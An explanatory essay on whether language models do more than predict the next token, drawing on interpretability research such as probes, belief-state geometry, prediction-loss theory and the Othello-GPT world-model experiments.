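# Do language models' internal structures show that they do more than predict the next token?

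## The next-token objective and the claim that models do nothing else

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network until it predicts the next word or fragment well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and solves problems.

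Pretraining rewards only prediction, so many people call the finished models next-word predictors and consider that description complete. Researchers examining the networks' internals have found structures that nobody programmed. For instance, one model keeps a running count of the characters in a line of text and uses it to predict where the line will break. Such findings may count against the description, or they may only show how the models predict. The answer depends on what it means to say that a model "does" something, which depends on some details of how the models work.

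### From text to probabilities

Language models take in and produce text as tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares three ways of dividing the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." into tokens. Dividing it into characters gives 36 tokens, and long texts become very long sequences. Dividing it into words gives about seven, but the vocabulary, which is the list of possible tokens, must then be huge, and a word missing from it cannot be written. Developers therefore use word segments such as "cious", "ing" and "pre", keep common words like "is" whole, and include single characters so that any text can be expressed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that the vocabulary is built from a body of text before training starts and never changes afterwards. Each token has an identifying number, and the network receives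 only these numbers, with no direct information about a token's spelling or length.

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. It first replaces each token's number with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and typically adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The resulting vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

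Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. Closer matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to one. Attention then takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which carry the information to be moved. A mask blocks later tokens, so the model cannot use the tokens it has to predict. The MLP processes each position separately.

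Each part adds its result to a running vector at that position instead of overwriting what came before. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and it does no processing of its own. Later layers use it to access what earlier layers added. In large models it can have tens of thousands of entries, so it has room for many pieces of information at once.

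After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $\ell_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

To write text, a surrounding program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

### How training scores a prediction

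The network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by reducing a number called the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.25 for the correct token gives a loss of about 1.39 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. If the network gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the whole text is their product, 0.1, and the three losses add up to 2.30, which is the negative logarithm of 0.1. Lowering the total loss therefore makes the training text as a whole more probable. Many papers,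 including *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026), divide the total by the number of positions to get a loss per token.

An algorithm then calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is all the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. The network goes through this process trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. During pretraining, the preceding text always comes from the data and never from the network's own guesses, a practice that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls teacher forcing. A wrong guess therefore raises the loss but doesn't change the text that follows.

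The loss formula does not specify how the network arrives at its probabilities. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which under this loss can at best approximate a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A network with a single attention layer and no MLP can also use patterns in which an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the current one. Both networks train on the same loss as a model with 96 layers, so the loss alone gives little idea of what the 96 layers compute.

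### What post-training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given rather than answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, explains. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to example instructions. Next, in preference tuning, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a short version of this sequence for Trinity Large, a model that the company Arcee released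 in preview. After fine-tuning, Arcee used checkable rewards where a task allowed it, and elsewhere used a second model that had learned to score answers.

"The objective" of a deployed model is therefore ambiguous, because several scoring rules have shaped the same weights in succession. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing the later stages as a removable filter on top of a neutral core, since they change the weights that also hold the model's knowledge and skills. Throughout these stages, the model still outputs a probability for every possible next token. But when the reward depends on whether a proof checks or a program runs, the model is not forecasting the next token of any existing text, and "prediction" describes only the format of its output.

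### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London gave a much-quoted version of the claim that models do nothing beyond prediction. His paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) considers the objection that models must do more than "just" predict the next token, because they sometimes solve reasoning problems that were absent from their training data. He replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He finds it noteworthy that prediction is enough to solve such problems, though unreliably.

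Shanahan argues that a model given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" predicts which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of the vast public body of human text, even though the person typing it seems to be asking about history. He says the same of a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The first answer is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel, but on his account this difference plays no part in what the model does.

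Shanahan's claim is more careful than the slogan people have made of it. It concerns the bare model, which he distinguishes from the chatbot or robot that contains it. He also denies that models paste together fragments of their training text. He considers whether training has produced internal mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, such as "knowledge" or "belief", but argues that these mechanisms cannot by themselves be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has no access to anything outside the text. He leaves more room for the possibility that models reason, but writes that one could fully trust a bare model's arguments only after reverse engineering it and finding a mechanism whose steps follow the logic of the problem.

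Shanahan has since complained of being misread. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he rejects the reductionist view and regrets some of his wording, including his statement that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. He would now say "cast as". His concern was with the proper use of words like "belief", and he did not intend "just" as a claim about what models ultimately are. Philosophers who attack the reductionist view still quote his sentence as its clearest statement.

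The statement that a language model predicts the next token is correct as a description of its inputs and outputs, and no discovery inside the network could refute it. Internal evidence bears on the stronger claim that this description leaves out nothing important about what the network does.

The claim that models only predict the next token is weaker for models that have been through post-training. Shanahan holds that post-training changes little, and that a fine-tuned model still represents the distribution of human text, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed" towards what raters approve of. This fits his example, in which fine-tuning replaces a rude remark about a politician with a bland one. It fits less well when a program checks the model's answers during training, because a correct answer to a new mathematical problem may be neither common in human text nor popular with raters.

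People often conflate the claim that models only predict the next token with the claim that they are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without any grasp of what the words mean. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who used it within a broader critique of large models and their social harms. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that neither claim obviously implies the other. A mechanism that predicts words might in principle use their meanings to do so, while a real parrot mimics sounds and predicts nothing.

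### Scoring, computing and pursuing

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating what the training objective measures, what the trained network computes, and what goals, if any, the network has.

Developers know what a network is scored on during training, because they wrote the loss and chose the rewards. Experiments can show, at least in part, what the network computes, meaning which quantities it derives from a text and by what steps. The claim that a network pursues something is stronger, because it means that the network has a learned objective, a goal that the network itself represents and searches for ways to achieve.

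In the line-break case, training scored the probability of a line-break token at each position. The network computes a character count, which is not a term in the loss formula. Neither fact shows that the network represents accurate prediction or tidy lines as a goal, since a system can compute something without pursuing a goal, as a pocket calculator does with sums. The same caution applies to the reductive claim that "the model's goal is to predict the next token", which presents a fact about the training rule as a fact about the network.

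Lin draws two similar distinctions, between the pretraining objective and the deployed system, and between competence at tasks and agency. The first matters because a product can gain abilities while its model stays the same. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

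### How researchers look inside

Researchers study what a network computes by examining its activations, the numbers it produces while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. They include the residual stream and the outputs of individual neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to some recognisable property, such as a word, a sentiment or a US state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the notion of a feature is still somewhat fuzzy.

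A probe tests whether a given quantity is present in the activations. A researcher runs the network on many texts for which the quantity is known, trains a simple model to predict it from the activations, and checks the result on new texts. Success shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. The information might be a by-product that has no effect on later layers, or the probe might be computing the quantity from simpler information in the activations.

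Researchers can go further than probing with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They suspected that the model first works out "Texas". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened too, while features that promote naming a capital stayed much the same. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A probe might have found "Texas" in the activations even if it were only associated with Dallas and played no part in the answer, but in that case replacing it would not have changed the answer.

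The suspicion came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers first train a more readable substitute for the network's MLPs, built from features of which only a few are active at a time. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and remove the minor contributions. On the Dallas prompt, the graph showed both the route through Texas and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin.

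Such a graph is a hypothesis, because the substitute may work differently from the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model on varied prompts, excluding easy ones, and its top-ranked next token matched the original's half the time. They add correction terms to each graph to make the output match, but these terms have no interpretation of their own. The graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

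Researchers have switched off one part of a network and seen other parts take over its function, an effect that Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair". If an intervention like this leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the part originally contributed nothing to the output.

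## What accurate next-token prediction requires

The lowest pretraining loss a predictor could reach is above zero, because nobody can foresee every word of a text. Reaching that minimum would require a good deal of information about the text that is not in the loss formula.

### From single tokens to whole documents

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

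$$q(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

This is why any document's next-token losses add up to the loss on the whole document, as they did for the earlier three-token text.

Now let $p$ be the true distribution of texts, meaning the probability with which each possible document occurs, and let $q$ be the model's. Averaged over documents drawn from $p$, the total loss splits into two terms, as Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, set out:

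$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log q(x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model's expected loss can be lower. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A perfect next-token predictor is therefore a perfect model of whole documents.

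Suppose a source writes either "yes yes" or "no no", equally often. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 at both positions matches the word frequencies exactly, but its total loss is 1.39 nats, while the entropy of the source is only 0.69 nats. To remove the other 0.69 nats, the model has to use the first word to predict the second. In ordinary text, such dependencies include grammar, rhyme, the plot of a story and the steps of a proof, and a model that misses any of them has a higher loss than necessary.

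### Why counting characters lowers the loss

Many plain-text documents have a fixed line width, so the writer or the software starts a new line when the next word would not fit. The loss at each position has one part for predicting whether a line break comes next and, if it does not, a second part for predicting which other token does.

Suppose that one token in ten is a line break. A predictor that uses only this rate gives a break a probability of 0.1 at every position. Its average loss on the break decision is

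$$-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.325 \text{ nats per token}$$

A predictor that also tracks the length of the current line can do better. Suppose that at 70 of every 100 positions the line has plenty of room and never breaks, so all ten breaks fall among the other 30. The predictor can then give a break a probability of zero at the 70 positions and one third at the 30, which lowers the average loss to 0.191 nats. The remaining uncertainty is whether the next word will fit. If a guess at that word lets the predictor say with 95% confidence whether the line breaks at each of the 30 positions, and it is right 95% of the time, the loss falls to 0.060 nats.

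The 70 positions and the 95% are illustrative, but with these figures the predictor has cut the original loss by more than four fifths. A reduction of 0.265 nats per token makes a 100-token passage about 300 billion times more probable.

A token's ID number does not indicate how many characters the token has. To lower its loss by predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, a network must therefore learn each token's length, add up the lengths since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines and estimate the length of the next word. The loss formula includes none of these quantities, but computing them lowers the loss. This is a reason to expect a network that predicts such text well to count characters, though it does not show how the network counts them.

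### A theorem about imperfect predictors

Trained models never match the true distribution exactly. A model could have a loss close to the minimum and still write text with obvious faults, if each fault raised the loss only slightly. Cao and Vempala asked what minimising next-token loss guarantees about longer stretches of text.

A distinguisher is a test that takes the beginning of a document and the $k$ tokens that follow, and returns 0 or 1. It might return 1 when the $k$ tokens contain a grammatical error or an arithmetic mistake. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two soon writes ungrammatical sentences, so a grammar check on four or more words would easily distinguish its output from real text.

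The central step of the proof turns any such test into an improvement of the model. Suppose a test $d$ has advantage $\alpha$. Take the model's probability for each possible continuation $s$ of a text $c$, and reduce it if the test flags that continuation:

$$q'(s \mid c) = \frac{q(s \mid c)\, e^{-\alpha\, d(c, s)}}{Z(c)}$$

Here $Z(c)$ rescales the results so they add up to one. Cao and Vempala prove that making this correction in successive blocks of $k$ tokens lowers the average next-token loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. They also show that a slightly larger network can make the correction.

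If the loss of the best network of one size is less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$ above that of the best network of the next size up, no test within the theorem's size limit can have an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$, because the larger network could have used that test to lower the loss further. Developers can therefore rule out such tests without knowing what they are, by minimising the loss and checking that a slightly larger network gains little. Since the loss starts at a finite value, it can fall by $\varepsilon^2/4k$ only a limited number of times as the size goes up. Choosing at random from a range of ten times that many sizes therefore gives a probability of at least 0.9 of picking one where the next size up gains less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$. The required network size grows polynomially with $k$, the size of the test and $1/\varepsilon$, and does not depend on the length of the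 document.

Any fault that a small network could detect in a short continuation therefore gives a way to lower the next-token loss. But the guaranteed reduction can be tiny. If a test looks at 20 tokens at a time and flags the model's text ten percentage points more often than real text, the formula guarantees a reduction of only 0.000125 nats per token. In the example above, knowing about line breaks reduced the loss by about 2,000 times as much. The actual reduction may be larger than the guarantee, but the theorem may rule out such a fault only when the loss is very close to its minimum.

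The theorem also assumes that training finds that minimum. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which may stop at a worse network, and they train on a finite set of documents instead of the true distribution. Cao and Vempala do not establish how many documents training would need. Their proof covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text token by token and carry a fixed number of values forward, whereas most current language models are transformers. The guarantee covers only the next $k$ tokens after real text, not a long document that the model continues from its own output.

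Running time is a more fundamental obstacle. The network in the proof goes through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens, so its running time can grow exponentially with $k$. For some texts this is probably unavoidable. A small network can check the answer to "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" by multiplying the proposed factors and testing that each is prime. A model that always passes this check must be able to factor, which computer scientists believe takes infeasibly long for large enough numbers.

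### Belief states

Cao and Vempala's theorem applies to a model's output, whatever internal mechanism produces it. A different theory, computational mechanics, describes what information an ideal predictor must keep as it reads. It treats text as the output of a source whose state the predictor cannot see. The simplest such source is a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states and, at each step, emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities.

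Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Its three hidden states are the three places in this pattern. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each place a probability of one third. Such a list of probabilities over the hidden states is called a belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about belief in the everyday sense. When a token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state $\eta$ into a new one:

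$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

For each pair of states, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the source emits $x$ and moves from the first to the second. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

If the reader first sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the random digit comes next with probability two thirds and the fixed 0 with probability one third. If a 0 follows, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the odds are even, as they were before the reader had seen anything. But if another 0 arrives, it must be the fixed 0, so a reader who kept track can be certain that a 1 comes next. A reader who had returned to the starting belief because the odds were the same would give that 1 a probability of only two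 thirds and incur a loss of 0.41 nats instead of zero.

A predictor has to preserve some distinctions that affect later tokens but not the next one. Training on next-token loss can produce this behaviour in a transformer because the loss on later tokens also adjusts the computation at earlier ones, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out.

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer represents belief states. They trained a small one on sequences from a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state over three hidden states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts this pattern without reference to the network.

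They then recorded the 64 activations in the network's final residual stream for every input, and used linear regression to map them as closely as possible to the correct belief states. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. To check that the regression had not created the pattern, they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and found that it worked about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

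For Mess3, though, the belief state carries the same information as the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would also pass this test. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2$ = 0.31). The researchers could recover the belief states only by combining the activations of all layers. The final layer alone did not contain them, which makes sense because only the information that determines the next token is needed there.

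These experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They showed that the network contained the information but did not test whether the network used it or how the network updated it.

### Belief states in larger models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six openly available language models with ordinary pretraining. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov sources, 30 of which they designed for the study. The model had to infer the source's rules from the prompt while tracking the source's hidden state. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

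Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Writing in an unrelated belief state made the models' predictions much worse, while writing in a suitable one left them about as good as before. This is good evidence that the models use the information. However, the researchers had selected sources that the models could already predict well. Qwen3.5-9B, their main example, typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters, so its output did not use all the information in its activations. Some of the results were weaker or absent in Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model.

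Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that training texts come from many sources, so a good predictor has to adapt to the source of the text it is given. This makes it less surprising that a model can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar source from a prompt.

Natural language is harder to study because nobody can list its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a hidden variable to the text. While a language model wrote ordinary text, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. He then trained a small transformer on the resulting text alone. A probe on this transformer recovered the ideal belief state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the active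 direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

Most of that result does not depend on tracking how the variable moves. A second transformer was trained on text that had the same eight directions but jumped between them at random. It could recognise the current direction from the recent text, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test, although its training text did not contain the ring. Jerpelea takes the remaining 0.08 as evidence that the first transformer had also learned which direction tends to follow which.

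The evidence is even weaker for models in which researchers haven't planted a structure to find. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of the features of pretrained language models for groups that might encode a belief state. Only one group had support from both predictive tests and interventions, and the paper presents its findings as preliminary.

### Whether predicting a text is harder than writing it

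The source with the two random digits needs only five hidden states to generate its output, but a predictor has to distinguish 36 belief states because it can only infer from the tokens which state the source might be in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a much broader argument of this kind in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was responding to the idea that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He points out that the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply to make such a list, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper well may require more insight than writing it, because the writer is reporting what an experiment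 found. Making a mistake takes no special skill, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing that person very well.

Calculating the loss supports the example with the primes. If both primes have 300 digits, a predictor that uses only this fact has a loss of about 684 nats on the first one, because there are roughly $10^{297}$ such primes. A predictor that could factor the product would avoid nearly all of that loss. The difficulty also depends on the order of the text. If the primes came first and the product last, the predictor would only have to multiply. Because next-token prediction runs from left to right, a text can be easy to produce in one order and very hard to predict in another.

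The argument therefore shows that human ability doesn't set a ceiling, since the loss can keep falling past the point any human predictor could reach. But a real network won't necessarily get there. No known method factors a 600-digit number of this kind in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer, so a real network's loss will still include the 684 nats. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a mind that assigns a 20% probability to a nonsense word someone is about to make up. If an ordinary predictor gave that word one chance in a million, the improvement would lower the loss by about 12 nats, but only on that one token. A network of limited size can usually lower its total loss more by getting slightly better at common patterns such as line breaks.

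Yudkowsky goes further and claims that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". A critic in the comments on the post called this comparison a type error. The critic argued that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as unlimited a task as predicting the internet perfectly. In the critic's view, two tasks can be compared only at stated levels of performance. Even then it is unclear which is harder, because humans could not match GPT-4 at predicting text, and GPT-4 would fail at much of what humans do. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that learning to imitate humans can require abilities that humans lack, and that he was not comparing the two tasks at perfect performance.

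Another commenter in the same discussion repeated AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. Unlike in pretraining, when a model writes, each small error becomes part of its own input, and the text drifts away from anything in the training data. In the commenter's example from 2023, ChatGPT wrongly wrote in a chess analysis that a queen had been captured, then continued as if this were true. By the chain rule of probability, a perfect predictor would not have this problem, but an imperfect one can. Others replied that people also make such slips and correct them, and that a model might learn to do the same.

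The title of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is also a stronger claim than the post's argument supports. A later reviewer objected that showing that the training task is prediction doesn't establish what the trained models are. A network could lower its prediction loss by imitating the steps of human reasoning, if that were the most efficient way to work out what a person would write next.

### Information and algorithms

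This theory can show how much a piece of information would improve prediction, but not how a network computes it. For example, it can show that knowing the line length would reduce the loss by a quarter of a nat per token, but a network could estimate that length by adding up characters exactly or by multiplying the number of tokens by an average. Training favours the more accurate method only if the network can learn it and has enough capacity for it.

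Even for the simple Mess3 source, the network's design affects the method. Bayes' rule works through a text in order and calculates each belief state from the one before, but attention handles all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the attention part of a one-layer transformer computes something close to

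$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right]$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The network starts from the belief it would have without any text and adds a separate correction for each token, ignoring how the tokens bear on one another. The result is a different fractal from the correct one. The correct pattern appears only after the MLP has processed it.

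Networks may also fail to represent information that would lower their loss. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten. When the processes were independent, separate tracking was just as accurate, and the networks' activations settled at about 11 dimensions. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate than tracking the combinations. The networks still developed the ten-dimensional representation within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the representation later expanded, which improved the networks' predictions, but with light noise it remained throughout training.

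The amount of training data can also affect which algorithm a network learns. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers with hand-designed networks on artificial text generated from a tree of hidden symbols. The transformers' activations matched one of two algorithms, depending on how much text they had trained on and on a setting of the process that generated the text. Networks that learn addition also differ in their methods, so finding out which algorithm a network uses requires examining that network.

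## Models trained on games, routes and orbits

Researchers have also trained transformers on artificial sequences with far more hidden states than the sources in the belief-state experiments, such as the moves of a board game. The rules determine the exact position after every move, so researchers can compare the network's activations with the true state. They can also leave that state out of the training data, so that if it appears in the activations, the network must have computed it from the tokens.

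### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

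The network received each game as a sequence of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square played, without a board, the rules or any information about which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Another copy, trained on about 112,000 games from human championships, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

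Memorised games cannot explain these results. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model after removing every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes on the network trained on random games were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. With a small neural network as the probe, the error fell to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time on the untrained network, so most of the improvement came from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probe working out the board itself.

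To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They took an unfinished game, picked a square and chose a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They then adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe read the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use activations that still reflect the original board.

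The researchers compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move counts as two errors because it displaces a legal one, so the edited network's top $N$ moves included about one illegal move in every 17 cases.

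In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. It could not have learned the right moves for these boards from any game in its training data. This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone produced a record of a hidden state, and that the network uses it to determine its output.

Othello-GPT can learn to predict legal moves from random games without learning which moves are good. When Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, the predictions of the model trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that make a move legal. The predictions of the copy trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found representations of future moves in a chess network trained to win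 (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that Othello-GPT records each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so no fixed direction in the activations stands for "black". Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for colour never got above 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, so this encoding does not need a deep network.

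The linear encoding also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors on average, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

Researchers also traced part of the computation. In the first layer, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the sequence) copy information about which squares players have used to later positions. A linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% of the time after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also represents which discs change colour on each move.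 With only eight layers, the transformer cannot apply up to 60 of these updates in succession, as a person tracking the board could.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that the models' board features were very similar.

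### One board model or many local rules

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes an attempt to reverse engineer the whole network. It presents evidence that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, a rule might mark C4 as "flipped" if the last move was B4, C4 held an opposing disc and D4 held one of the player's own. A different rule would cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but thought it more likely that it contains only the rules.

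Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses more than one method. They compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the network's provisional output picked out exactly the legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves often came first. Few squares are empty late in the game, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves. The board record still mattered at that stage, since editing it gave 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, regard parallel mechanisms of this general kind as a reason to think any understanding in language models is very different from human understanding.

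Whether these findings count against a "world model" depends on what the term means. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Roughly, a network uses a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state of the world, and that state is enough to determine the output. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan, and then that position into motor commands. They add checks to make sure the state is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

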